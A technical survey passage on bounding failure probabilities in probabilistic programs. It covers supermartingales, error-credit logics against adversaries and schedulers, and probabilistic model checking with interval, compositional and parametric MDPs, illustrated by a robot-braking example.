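The program fails if the hare wins, which takes 50 jumps in the first 59 rounds. To rule out 50 jumps, an aHL proof would have to assert that the hare rests on at least ten draws. Each assertion adds 0.5 to the failure bound, so the union bound is at least 5 and therefore useless here.

What works is a function f of the two positions that meets these conditions:

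- f is never negative.
- f is at least 1 wherever the hare has won.
- Before each round, f is at least its average value after the round.

The starting value of f is then an upper bound on the failure probability. The average of f can't rise, so after any number of rounds it is at most the starting value. The average is also at least the probability of having failed by then, because f is at least 1 on every failed run and never negative.

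A quantity whose average never rises is a *supermartingale*. Wang and colleagues look for one of the form

f = exp(a × tortoise + b × hare + c).

The best choice is a ≈ −1.187, b ≈ 0.857 and c ≈ 31.79. (The paper prints 4.26 for b, but that value violates the averaging condition, while 0.857 reproduces the published bound.) With these values, f behaves like a supply of error credits:

```
at the start             0.000000152
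after a jump             multiply by 1.695
after a rest             multiply by 0.305
average factor           0.5 × 1.695 + 0.5 × 0.305 = 1
when the hare has won    at least 1
```

Each rest cancels more than two jumps, so f reaches 1 only in runs with very few rests. The resulting bound is 1.52 × 10⁻⁷, roughly six times the exact probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ given by the binomial distribution. The bound comes from checking a single round, while the exact probability requires adding up all the ways the hare can win.

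The exponential form also makes the search easy. The factors for a jump and a rest don't depend on the positions, so one inequality covers every round. Wang and colleagues show that finding the best function of this form is a convex optimisation problem when the program's conditions and updates are linear, and standard solvers handle such problems well. Their method always finds a function as close to the best as desired, if one of this form exists. It took at most 1.72 seconds on any benchmark.

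| Event | Earlier bound | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| a sum exceeds its average by at least 25 | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| coupon collection takes more than 100 steps | 0.006 | 0.00007 |
| a random walk takes more than 500 steps | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| a three-dimensional walk violates its assertion | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻²⁰⁷⁶ |

The last row is the most striking but probably the least useful, because the chance that the program misdescribes the system exceeds the calculated risk long before that risk falls to 10⁻²⁰⁷⁶. The coupon row is a better reason to use the method, because a designer might well reject a risk of 0.006 but accept one of 0.00007.

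Wang and colleagues also offer an older style of search, which finds a linear quantity that falls on average and then uses Hoeffding's lemma to convert it into an exponential bound. This search is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. It took 41 to 127 seconds and gave a weaker bound on every benchmark, including 0.0009 for the race.

Neither search is fully automatic. Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which states each program can reach, although other tools can supply such facts. Their programs also can't contain choices without known probabilities, such as an opponent's decisions.

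### Proofs that cover every number of rounds

Smith and colleagues automate union-bound proofs for loops with a method they call *trace abstraction modulo probability*. A trace is one path through the program, such as "enter the loop, go round twice, leave". The method picks a trace that the proof doesn't yet cover and labels each point on it with a condition and a bound on the probability that the condition is false. It then tries to extend these labels to other traces and stops once the proof covers the whole program.

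Suppose a loop adds Laplace noise to n numbers and exceeds the error limit with probability p in each round. From a trace with one round of the loop, the tool finds the label "the first i values are accurate, except with probability p × i". Another round raises the bound to p × (i + 1), which is the same label with i + 1 in place of i. The label therefore holds for any number of rounds, and the failure bound at the exit is p × n, with n still a variable.

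The tool proved accuracy bounds for six privacy algorithms in 2 to 98 seconds each. For one of them, which looks for the first query above a noisy threshold, it gave half of the budget to the threshold and divided the other half equally among the queries, a split it found on its 22nd attempt. The hardest algorithm took 941 attempts, and the number of possible splits grows quickly with the number of random draws.

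These machine-found proofs also depend on a built-in list of facts about each distribution. For Laplace noise, the list contains the shorter bound that can fail when the noise takes only whole-number values. The paper defines its noise that way, so the accuracy bounds that rely on this entry need a small correction.

A label's failure bound may depend on the round counter but not on a random value. The tool cannot find the function for the race, because that function depends on the hare's position, which is random.

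### Programs on unreliable hardware

Long loops matter especially on chips that save energy by tolerating occasional errors, because a program performs a great many operations, even though each one is very reliable. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) introduced Rely, a programming language for such chips. According to the project's web page, *Quantitative Reliability of Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware*, developers state how reliable each result of a function must be, and the analysis checks these requirements against a specification of the hardware.

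Rely multiplies the success probabilities of the operations, which assumes that they fail independently. Das and Dey (2024) make the same assumption in *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs*. For example, `x = x + 3` reads x, adds 3 and writes the result, so its success probability is the product of the success probabilities of those three operations. They also account for faulty operations that return the right result by chance, as a faulty comparison does half the time if it returns "true" or "false" at random.

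Three of the tools have analysed the same video encoder routine, which compares 20 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels (5,120 pixels). Each unreliable operation fails with probability 10⁻⁷. The table gives lower bounds on the probability that no operation fails.

| Analysis | Success probability | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 0.992832 | 0.007168 |
| Rely | 0.994885 | 0.005115 |
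| Wang and colleagues | 0.998463 | 0.001537 |

The three analyses evidently use different models of the routine. This seems to explain Smith and colleagues' lower figure better than the reason they give, which is that they do not assume independence. Their failure bound of 0.007168 corresponds to 71,680 operations that each fail with probability 10⁻⁷. If these operations failed independently, the overall failure probability would be 0.007142, which is almost the same. Rely's figure corresponds to about 51,300 operations, and that of Wang and colleagues to about 15,400. Wang and colleagues say that they simplified the routine to fit their method, so their figure is no evidence that the method is more precise.

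The main advantage of trace abstraction in this example is its formula. For any number and size of blocks, the failure probability is at most

1.4 × 10⁻⁶ × blocks × height × width.

If a designer can accept a failure probability of 0.01, the bound allows at most 27 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. For 20 blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, the bound is about 0.029. Rely, by contrast, requires a constant limit on the number of iterations of loops over unreliable data so that it can unroll them.

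Wang and colleagues reach their figure by bounding the probability of success from below. They reverse the averaging condition, so that f is at most its average after each round, and require f to be bounded and the program to finish with probability 1. Without the requirement to finish, f = 1 everywhere would meet the conditions for a loop that never ends, even though that loop never succeeds. If a program finishes with probability 1, the true probability of success is the only bounded function that has the right values at the end and whose value before each round equals its average after it. *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points* (2025) uses this kind of uniqueness as the basis for a general approach to lower bounds.

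### Requirements about endless runs

The methods above bound the probability that something bad happens at a definite moment. Some requirements concern an endless run as a whole, such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again". No finite part of a run can violate this requirement, because the robot could still return later. It belongs to the *ω-regular properties*, a large class of properties of infinite runs that finite automata can describe.

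Much of the newest work on supermartingales deals with this class, including *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), while *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) is about certificates for numerical probabilities. A certificate here is a function like the one for the race, which anyone can check one round at a time. For a robot that only has to avoid hitting an obstacle, the simpler conditions used for the race are enough.

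## Handling unknown code, adversaries and schedulers

So far, a program's behaviour has depended only on its text and its random draws. In many systems it also depends on choices made by something else, such as a user who words the next query after reading the last answer, a plug-in whose code is unknown, or an operating system that decides which thread runs next. These choices follow no known probability distribution, so a failure bound has to hold for all of them. Researchers call whatever makes the choices an *adversary*, even when nobody intends harm. An *adaptive* adversary sees the results of all earlier random draws before each choice, while an *oblivious* adversary knows the program but must fix all its choices before the first draw.

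### An opponent who picks the weather

If an opponent, rather than chance, decides whether the robot meets fog, the total rises from 0.004412 to 0.0218, the backward calculation's figure for fog. The opponent gains nothing by waiting for the label before changing the weather, because fog is the worst weather for both the camera and the backup sensor.

| Method | Fog with probability 0.1 | Opponent picks the weather |
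|---|---|---|
| aHL | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Camera's average plus brake | 0.021 | not valid |
| Backward calculation or error credits | 0.004412 | 0.0218 |

aHL's total stays the same because its proof claims nothing about the weather and already uses the camera's fog figure. The total of 0.021 relies on the camera's average of 0.019, and it is now false, since the robot fails with probability 0.0218.

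Any average guarantee can fail in this way, because it holds for only one distribution of starting states and the opponent now chooses the distribution. The route planner also changed the distribution for the camera, though by accident. A per-state guarantee still holds, because the step fails with probability at most β from every allowed starting state, whatever the opponent has seen and done. Someone still has to show that the opponent can't break the precondition, for example by pushing the robot above the brake's speed limit.

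Per-state guarantees also cover long runs. An opponent who picks the weather before each of 100 trips, after seeing how all the earlier trips went, can't raise the probability of at least one failure above 0.890, which is the probability when every trip is in fog.

### Adaptive queries in aHL

aHL has a rule for calls to external procedures, whose code is unknown. Barthe and colleagues give these procedures a separate memory, so they can't change the program's own variables. The proof may assume only that the returned value has the right type, for instance that it is a whole number. Any claim about the state after the call must therefore hold for every value of that type. In exchange, the call adds nothing to the index.

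One example is the *Sparse Vector* algorithm, which reports whether the answer to each of Q numerical queries about a private database is above a threshold. It adds Laplace noise to the threshold once and to each answer separately. An external procedure chooses the queries and sees each reply before choosing the next one.

```
noisy threshold := threshold + noise            β/(Q + 1)
repeat Q times:
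    query := external call(previous reply)      0
    noisy answer := true answer + new noise     β/(Q + 1)
    reply := "above" or "below"
```

β in total
```

The program draws the noise for each query only after the query is fixed, and the bound on that noise holds for every possible query. So with probability at least 1 − β, every reply is correct to within (6/ε) × log(2(Q + 1)/β). The paper omits the factor of 2, but its whole-number noise requires it, as with report-noisy-max. With ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the error bound is about 50 for 100 queries and 77 for 10,000. The proof would still hold if the opponent could read the noisy threshold.

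Allowing for every return value also limits the rule, because the proof has to treat the external procedure as if it could read all of the program's memory. aHL therefore can't use the fact that a value is hidden from the procedure.

### Guessing before or after the draw

Li and colleagues use two short programs to illustrate the problem in their July 2026 paper on the logic Elton. Here, the secret is one of 1,000 numbers, and the program fails if the unknown code guesses it.

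```
guess1:   i := call unknown code
          j := whole number from 1 to 1,000
          fail if i = j

guess2:   j := whole number from 1 to 1,000
          i := call unknown code
          fail if i = j
```

Both programs fail with probability at most 1/1,000. In the paper's notation, this bound is 1/(N + 1), where N + 1 is the number of possible values of the secret. In `guess2` the code runs after the draw, but it cannot access j, so the order makes no difference.

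The proof for `guess1` needs only Eris's rules and the type of the unknown code, which guarantees that the code returns a whole number if it returns at all. The proof starts with 0.001 credits. After the code returns some i, the proof spends all the credits to rule out drawing j = i.

In `guess2`, j is drawn first, so the proof has to distribute its credits over the values of j before i is known. Eris's rules then treat each value of j separately, and for each one the unknown code might return that same value. The proof would therefore need a full credit after every outcome, which means a full credit at the start. As far as Li and colleagues know, Eris's standard rules can't prove the bound of 0.001.

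Li and colleagues show that Eris would become unsound if it added the standard rules for *prophecy variables*, which logics for ordinary programs use to refer to future values such as i. They describe a workaround for `guess2`, which is to prove in a second logic, Clutch, that it is equivalent to `guess1` and then use Eris's bound for `guess1`. The workaround fails if the code may guess repeatedly and the program stops after a correct guess, because moving the calls ahead of the draw requires knowing how many there will be.

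### Delaying the draw

Elton instead postpones the draw. The proof replaces the ordinary random draw with a *delayed sampling*, which returns a label for an *urn*, the set of values that the number may still have. The program can calculate with the label symbolically, for example by adding 1 to it. An *urn resource* in the proof records that the number is uniformly distributed over the set. The proof for `guess2` then runs as follows:

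```
create     j labels an urn with 1, ..., 1,000      0.001 credits
call       the unknown code returns i              0.001 credits
resolve    draw j now and exclude j = i            0 credits
promote    replace the symbolic "i = j" by "false"
```

Delayed sampling is used only in the proof. Li and colleagues prove that any bound obtained with it also holds for the original program with its ordinary draw.

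The method would be unsound if unknown code could look inside the urn, so Elton allows such code to receive only ordinary values. Another of the paper's programs stores a fair random bit and gives unknown code two functions, one that tosses the bit again and one that reverses it. Elton can prove that if the code returns, the bit is still fair, however often the code called these functions. If a third function let the code read the bit, the code could force it to be 1. The proof would then fail because the program has to resolve the urn before it can return the bit.

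A proof can also resolve an urn a little at a time. If the code has ten guesses at one of 1,000 numbers, the proof starts with 10/1,000 credits. Excluding the first wrong guess leaves 999 numbers and 9/999 credits, excluding the second leaves 998 numbers and 8/998 credits, and so on until no credits remain. In general, M guesses at one of N + 1 numbers succeed with probability at most M/(N + 1), even if the code chooses each guess after learning that the last one was wrong.

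The same technique bounds the probability of reversing a hash function. A program draws a secret, computes its hash code and gives the code to an adversary, who may hash M values before naming one. The adversary wins if that value has the same hash code as the secret. It can succeed by finding the secret or by finding another value with the same code, and the final check counts as one more attempt, so the bound is

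(M + 1) × (1/number of secrets + 1/number of hash codes).

With a million secrets, a billion codes and 999 attempts, this is 0.001001.

The largest example concerns *discrete logarithms*, on which much of cryptography relies. In a group with p elements, where p is prime, the adversary receives a generator g and the element g^x and has to find x. It can multiply, invert and compare elements, but it can't see how the computer represents them. After M multiplications and inversions, it succeeds with probability at most

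(2 + M(M + 3)/2) / p.

M is squared because each new element might coincide with any earlier one, and a coincidence could reveal x. The bound reaches 1/2 only when M is close to the square root of p. Li and colleagues believe theirs is the first machine-checked proof in which the adversary can choose each operation after seeing the earlier results. The result doesn't cover attacks that exploit the representation of a particular group.

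Urns currently hold only finite sets with uniform distributions, and Li and colleagues themselves call the approach "arguably convoluted".

### Threads and schedulers

In a program with several threads, the scheduler is an adversary too. *Modular Reasoning about Error Bounds for Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) extends error credits to such programs with a logic called Coneris. Its bounds hold for every scheduler, including one that reads the whole memory and makes random choices of its own.

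In their opening example, two threads each draw a number from 0 to 3 and add it to a shared counter. The program fails if the counter ends at 0, which requires both draws to be 0 and so has probability 1/16. The usual rule for parallel threads divides the proof's resources between them, so each thread would get 1/32 credit. A thread that draws 0 can increase its share to at most 1/8. If both draw 0, the threads have at most 1/4 credit together, but the proof needs a full credit.

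Coneris solves this by keeping the credits in a shared *invariant*, an assertion that any thread may use for a single indivisible step if it restores the assertion afterwards:

```
no thread has drawn yet            1/16 credit
one thread has drawn, and got 0    1/4 credit
both threads have drawn 0          1 credit
some thread has drawn 1, 2 or 3    0 credits
```

Whichever thread draws first uses the 1/16 credit, and the other uses what is left. The scheduler can change the order of the threads but not the total.

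Sometimes it is easier to bound a failure probability after replacing a concurrent component with a simpler one. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) presents Foxtrot, a logic for justifying such replacements. One component *refines* another if putting it in the other's place, in any surrounding program, never raises the program's highest probability of terminating over all schedulers. This definition also covers failure, because we can choose a surrounding program that terminates exactly when the component violates its requirement.

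For example, Foxtrot can prove that two threads drawing a 3-bit and a 5-bit number are together equivalent to a single 8-bit draw. For every scheduler of the first program, the proof has to construct a matching scheduler for the second. Randomness makes this harder, because the scheduler may act differently after each random outcome. Earlier logics for sequential programs had a rule that let a proof fix the second program's draws in advance, but that rule is unsound here.

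### When the scheduler can't see the draws

Some algorithms work only if the scheduler is oblivious. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Program Logic for Concurrent Randomized Programs in the Oblivious Adversary Model*, verify one that lets threads agree on a value. Thread number i runs this code, with `shared` starting at 0:

```
while shared = 0:
    toss a coin that shows heads with probability p
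    if heads:  shared := i
result := shared
```

The algorithm fails if the threads end with different results. Against any oblivious scheduler, n threads agree with probability at least (1 − p)^(n − 1). For two threads and p = 0.01, the failure probability is therefore at most 0.01.

An all-seeing scheduler can make the two threads disagree with probability 1. It runs thread 1 until the coin shows heads, then pauses that thread just before it writes to `shared`. Next it runs thread 2 until that thread has written 2 and returned 2. It then resumes thread 1, which overwrites the 2 with a 1 and returns 1. An oblivious scheduler can't do this reliably because its choices can't depend on when the coin shows heads. Coneris can't prove the bound of 0.01 because its bounds must hold for all-seeing schedulers too.

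*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) treats obliviousness as a form of independence. It models the adversary as a list of choices written before the program starts. In the main example, a cache holds one of two memory pages, chosen at random, and the adversary requests a page. After a miss, the program again picks a random page to keep. An adaptive adversary can make every request miss, but an oblivious adversary's request is independent of the cached page, so ten requests in a row all miss with probability 1/1,024.

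Even a list written in advance can become correlated with a random draw. Chen and colleagues give this example:

```
x := 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5
if x = 0:  y := next choice on the list
z := next choice on the list
```

Suppose the list starts with 1, 0. If x is 1, then z takes the first entry, which is 1. If x is 0, then y takes the first entry and z takes the second, which is 0. So z always equals x, although the adversary never saw x. The logic therefore distinguishes private draws from draws that may have leaked in this way, and a proof can assume that the adversary's next choice is independent of a draw only if that draw is private. Chen and colleagues checked the logic and their case studies in the proof assistant Lean 4, using Claude Code to translate their handwritten proofs.

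Fan and colleagues think the oblivious model naturally describes most real schedulers, such as those that give each thread a turn in a fixed order. But anyone applying the model to a particular controller still has to check that random outcomes don't affect the schedule. For instance, if the robot's software takes longer after a wrong label, the timing may change which thread runs next. A bound that holds against an all-seeing scheduler doesn't need this check, because it also holds against an oblivious one.

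## Computing the total with a probabilistic model checker

The logics in earlier sections usually require a person to choose an intermediate claim, a division of credits or a loop invariant. A *probabilistic model checker* needs none of these. The user describes a system with finitely many states, and the checker computes the failure probability, which for the robot is again 0.004412. Two of the best-known checkers are PRISM and Storm.

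### From a program to equations

A *Markov chain* is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. In PRISM's input language, the robot is the following Markov chain:

```
dtmc
module robot
  step   : [0..3] init 0;
  fog    : bool init false;
  wrong  : bool init false;
  failed : bool init false;

  [] step=0                 -> 0.1:(fog'=true)&(step'=1)      + 0.9:(step'=1);
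  [] step=1 & !fog          -> 0.01:(wrong'=true)&(step'=2)   + 0.99:(step'=2);
  [] step=1 & fog           -> 0.10:(wrong'=true)&(step'=2)   + 0.90:(step'=2);
  [] step=2 & !wrong        -> 0.002:(failed'=true)&(step'=3) + 0.998:(step'=3);
  [] step=2 & wrong & !fog  -> 0.05:(failed'=true)&(step'=3)  + 0.95:(step'=3);
  [] step=2 & wrong & fog   -> 0.20:(failed'=true)&(step'=3)  + 0.80:(step'=3);
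  [] step=3                 -> true;
endmodule
```

Given the query `P=? [ F failed ]`, the checker computes the probability that `failed` eventually becomes true. It first lists the 15 states that the robot can reach: one at the start, two after the weather draw, four after the label and eight at the end.

Let x(s) be the probability of reaching failure from state s. It is 1 if the robot has already failed and 0 if it can no longer fail. In every other state, it is the average of the values in the next states, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one equation per state:

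```
x(start)         =  0.9  × x(clear)         +  0.1  × x(fog)
x(clear)         =  0.99 × x(clear, right)  +  0.01 × x(clear, wrong)
x(fog)           =  0.90 × x(fog, right)    +  0.10 × x(fog, wrong)
x(clear, right)  =  0.002        x(clear, wrong)  =  0.05
x(fog, right)    =  0.002        x(fog, wrong)    =  0.20
```

Solving from the bottom up gives 0.00248 for clear weather, 0.0218 for fog and 0.004412 for the start.

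These numbers match those from the backward calculation with pre-expectations because both methods average over the outcomes of each draw. They differ only in how they represent the function. A pre-expectation is a formula that covers many states at once, while a model checker stores a separate number for each state.

If a program has a loop, some equations refer back to themselves. Take the three-sided die that a program rerolls after a 0, with failure on a 1. Its equation is

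x = 1/3 × x + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0,

and the solution is 1/2. A controller that freezes stays in one state forever, so its equation is x = x, which every number solves. The right answer is the smallest solution, 0, because an endless run doesn't count as a failure. Checkers therefore find all states from which failure is impossible and set them to 0 before they solve the rest.

The tortoise and hare race has fewer than 2,000 states, so a model checker can compute its failure probability, about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, without needing a supermartingale. The function that Wang and colleagues found in effect solves the same equations approximately, with an overestimate. That function is no harder to check for a longer race, but a model checker has to store every additional position.

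For large models, checkers often use *value iteration*. They start with 1 in the failed states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly replace each state's number with the average over its next states. After n rounds, each state's number is the probability of failing within n steps from that state. These numbers approach the answer from below, so stopping too early gives too low a total. The section on auditing a finished total covers such numerical errors.

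### When something other than chance decides

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a Markov chain in which some moves are chosen and not drawn at random. If an opponent picks the robot's weather, the equation for the start becomes

x(start) = the larger of x(clear) and x(fog) = 0.0218.

The query `Pmax=? [ F failed ]` computes this worst case. `Pmin=?` takes the smaller value instead and gives 0.00248, the best case.

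The rule that makes the choices is called the *scheduler*. It may use the whole history of the run, but for the highest or lowest probability of reaching a failure, there is always a best scheduler that uses only the current state, so one number per state suffices. The highest probabilities are also the solution of a *linear program*, which minimises a weighted sum under linear inequalities. Here each state's value must be at least the average under every available choice, and the checker finds the smallest such values. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the running time grows moderately with the number of states.

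A standard MDP scheduler is an adaptive adversary because its choices can depend on the current state, including the results of earlier draws. For the earlier example of two threads that agree on a value, the checker would therefore report 1, the value for an all-seeing scheduler, rather than 0.01, the bound for an oblivious one.

### The price of an exact total

A Markov chain needs a complete table of transition probabilities, with those out of each state adding up to 1, whereas an aHL proof can leave some out. The statement "The camera errs in at most 10% of foggy scenes" is not enough to fill in the table, because it doesn't specify exactly how often the camera gets the scene right.

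The other difficulty is the number of states. When components run side by side, their state counts multiply, because the checker has to distinguish every combination. Two copies of the robot have 15 × 15 = 225 states, six have about 11 million and ten have about 577 billion. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for efficient computation at roughly 10 million states, mainly because the table of moves has to fit in memory. Compact encodings called decision diagrams raise this limit for some models, but many MDPs have no compact encoding.

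Counters also multiply states, so a model of 100 trips that records the trip number can need up to 100 times as many states. The union bound just requires multiplying one index by 100, however complicated a trip is.

### Intervals instead of exact figures

An *interval MDP* relaxes the demand for exact figures. Each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit, and the checker considers every table within these limits whose rows add up to 1. Suppose tests show only that the camera's error rate in fog lies between 0.08 and 0.13. Then

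```
lowest total     0.9 × 0.00248 + 0.1 × (0.92 × 0.002 + 0.08 × 0.20)  =  0.00402
highest total    0.9 × 0.00248 + 0.1 × (0.87 × 0.002 + 0.13 × 0.20)  =  0.00501
```

Other unknowns widen the range by different amounts:

| Unknown figure | Interval | Total |
|---|---|---|
| camera's error rate in fog | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.00402 to 0.00501 |
| probability of fog | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.00345 to 0.00538 |
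| probability of fog | 0 to 1 | 0.00248 to 0.0218 |
| both figures for the backup sensor | 0 to 1 | 0.00196 to 0.0210 |

With no information about the weather, the upper end is the opponent's 0.0218. With no information about the backup sensor, it is very close to 0.021, the sum of the camera's average error rate and the brake's failure probability. An engineer can use such a table to decide which component to test next. For this robot, even a rough figure for the backup sensor is more useful than a precise one for the camera.

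To find the highest total, the checker gives each next state its lowest permitted probability and then hands out what remains, starting with the most dangerous state. Suppose the weather can also be snowy, and the robot fails with probability 0.05 in snow. The permitted probabilities are 0.7 to 0.9 for clear weather, 0.05 to 0.15 for fog and 0.05 to 0.2 for snow. The lower limits use up 0.8. Of the remaining 0.2, snow takes 0.15, which brings it to its limit, and fog takes 0.05. The total is

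0.7 × 0.00248 + 0.1 × 0.0218 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0139.

Using all three upper limits would give 0.0155, but those limits add up to 1.25, and probabilities must add up to 1. The same procedure handles the earlier example, where the backup sensor is more reliable than the brake. With an interval of 0 to 0.01 for the camera's error rate in clear weather, the checker picks 0, which is the worst case for that robot.

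Interval MDPs treat each state's probabilities as separate unknowns, which can make the result too pessimistic. For example, a sensor might have an unknown error rate between 0.1 and 0.9 and take two readings, with the system failing if the first is wrong and the second is right. If the error rate is p both times, the failure probability is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. An interval model can use an error rate of 0.9 for the first reading and 0.1 for the second, so its upper bound is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. A later section discusses where the intervals come from in perception models such as Cleaveland and colleagues' braking model.

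### Checking parallel components separately

To avoid multiplying states, a checker can analyse components one at a time. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* does this for components that run side by side. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, gave the first fully automated version for systems with both random draws and free choices. Their models are *probabilistic automata*, which are close to MDPs but have labelled moves. Two components carry out moves with a shared label together, and each carries out its other moves alone. The basic rule is

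```
M1 satisfies A with probability at least pA, whatever its environment does
in every environment where A has probability at least pA,
    M2 satisfies G with probability at least pG
--------------------------------------------------------------------------
M1 and M2 together satisfy G with probability at least pG
```

Both A and G have to be *safety properties*, which say that some bad sequence of events never occurs.

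In the paper's example, M1 is a controller that shuts down a device. It should send a warning first, but fails to with probability 0.2. M2 is the device, which always powers down correctly after a warning and fails with probability 0.1 without one. The assumption A is "the warning comes before the shutdown", with pA = 0.8, which the controller satisfies. In any environment that satisfies the assumption, the probability of a missing warning is at most 0.2, so the device fails with probability at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. This is also the exact failure probability of the combined system. An aHL proof can't give a bound below 0.1, because it has to rule out either a missing warning or a failure of the unwarned device.

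Checking the second premise means finding the largest failure probability among schedulers that also keep A's probability at 0.8 or more. This is a *multi-objective* problem because one scheduler has to meet conditions on two probabilities. An ordinary check ignores the assumption, so it would choose a scheduler that never warns the device and report 0.1. Restricting the search to schedulers that don't randomise would be worse. Such a scheduler either always warns, so the device never fails, or never warns, which violates the assumption. The check would then wrongly report that failure is impossible. The worst scheduler that satisfies the assumption warns with probability 0.8, and a linear program can find it.

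Applied to the robot, M1 could be the weather and the camera, and M2 the brake and the backup sensor. With the single assumption that the label is right with probability at least 0.981, the worst environment puts all the wrong labels in fog:

0.981 × 0.002 + 0.019 × 0.20 = 0.005762.

This is valid but about 31% higher than 0.004412, because the assumption doesn't mention the weather. The rule also accepts several assumptions at once. Adding "a wrong label in fog occurs with probability at most 0.01" leaves at most 0.009 for wrong labels in clear weather. The worst case is then

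0.981 × 0.002 + 0.009 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.004412.

The result is exact if the assumptions capture everything about M1 that affects M2's failures. If they leave something out, the rule gives the result for the worst environment the assumptions allow.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried the method on two network protocols. In the first, three processes use random draws to reach a consensus, and failure means they haven't decided by a given round. In the second, Zeroconf, a new device picks a network address and sends probes to check whether the address is taken.

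| Model | States | Whole model | Component by component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 150 million | 0.052483 in 78,955 s | 0.052483 in 376 s |
| Consensus, larger | 2.03 billion | out of memory | 0.000623 in 472 s |
| Zeroconf, 2 probes | 91,041 | 0.000020 in 39 s | 0.00031 in 9 s |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1.9 million | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in 592 s | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ in 108 s |

For consensus, the bounds matched the exact values wherever PRISM could compute them. For Zeroconf, the bound was about 15 times too high with two probes and about 9,500 times too high with eight. A designer who relied on it would greatly underestimate how much the extra probes help. The method was also slower than PRISM on some smaller models, because solving a large linear program takes longer than PRISM's usual techniques.

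A user can find out how loose a bound is without building the whole model. The check of M2 also produces the scheduler that causes the most failures. Fixing M2's choices to match this scheduler makes M2 much smaller, so the checker can then analyse it together with M1. The real system can reach the resulting failure probability, so the true worst case lies between that probability and the bound.

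A separate rule covers components that share no labels. In its simplest form, without assumptions, it multiplies their failure probabilities to bound the probability that both fail. The robot's camera and backup sensor share labels because both respond to the weather, so the rule rightly doesn't apply to them.

Someone still has to find good assumptions. *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, by Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, adapts an algorithm for learning automata to generate them automatically. The rule is incomplete, so a true bound may have no suitable assumption. In *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems*, Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012) instead use a whole automaton as the assumption, which must be able to imitate every move of the component it replaces. Their rule is complete because the component itself can always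 serve as the assumption. Their algorithm starts with a small, rough automaton and refines it after each failed check, taking at most as many rounds as the component has states. The requirement must also be an automaton that can imitate the system, which is stricter than a bound on one failure probability.

### Joining components end to end

The robot's components mostly run one after another. For such systems, *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) uses *open MDPs*, which have entrances and exits. Joining two of them connects the exits of the first to the entrances of the second.

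If a component has no free choices, a matrix with the probability of getting from each entrance to each exit says all that the others need to know. As with the steps of a random program, joining two components in sequence means multiplying their matrices. The robot's weather and camera form a component with one entrance and three exits. The brake and backup sensor form another, with three entrances:

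```
                          reaches this exit     fails from here
label right                    0.981                 0.002
label wrong, clear             0.009                 0.05
label wrong, fog               0.010                 0.20

total    0.981 × 0.002 + 0.009 × 0.05 + 0.010 × 0.20  =  0.004412
```

The result is exact because the exits distinguish everything that the second component depends on. If all wrong labels shared one exit, that exit wouldn't indicate the weather, so no single failure probability would be correct for the second component at the corresponding entrance. When exits lead back to earlier entrances, the method solves linear equations like the one for the die.

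Free choices complicate this, because the worst choice within a component depends on what comes after it. In an example from the 2024 paper, one scheduler reaches a component's two exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and another reaches them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the next component always fails after the first exit and fails with probability 0.1 after the second. The second scheduler is then worse, with a failure probability of 0.31 compared with 0.24 for the first. If the next component instead fails with probability 0.1 after the first exit and always fails after the second, the first scheduler is worse, with a failure probability of 0.42 compared with 0.13.

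The 2023 method therefore keeps one matrix for each scheduler and discards any that can't be optimal in any surroundings. It is exact if the schedulers depend only on the current state, which is enough for the best and worst case, and if the complete system finishes with probability 1 under every scheduler. The second condition comes from the paper's main goal of computing expected rewards, such as running time.

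The tool's main advantage is that it can reuse results. If a building has 50 identical floors, the tool analyses one floor and uses the result 50 times. It checked models with 100 million states or more in 6 to 130 seconds, and the time roughly doubled when the researchers hid half of the repetitions from it. On a smaller model of packet transmission, with 250,000 states, it took 1 to 3 seconds, while PRISM took about a minute. But it was this fast only because the researchers left the lower layer of the model whole and passed it to PRISM. When the tool broke everything down to single states, it ran out of time after 20 minutes.

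The number of schedulers can grow exponentially, so the 2024 method approximates the *Pareto curve* instead of listing them all. This curve is the set of combinations of exit probabilities in which none can rise unless another falls. The method approximates it from below and above, which gives an interval guaranteed to contain the exact value. Watanabe and colleagues report tight intervals for models with billions of states. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to requirements about endless runs, such as returning to a charger infinitely often with probability 1.

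### Unknown parameters and uncertain components

Sometimes the user wants a formula rather than a number. If e is the camera's error rate in fog, the robot's failure probability is

0.002432 + 0.0198 × e.

A designer who can accept a total of 0.005 can see that e may be at most about 0.129. In a *parametric* model, transition probabilities are polynomials in such unknowns, and each unknown has the same value wherever it occurs. A parametric model therefore gives the right bound of 0.25 for the sensor with two readings. However, checking a bound for all parameter values is coNP-hard, and no efficient algorithm is known for such problems.

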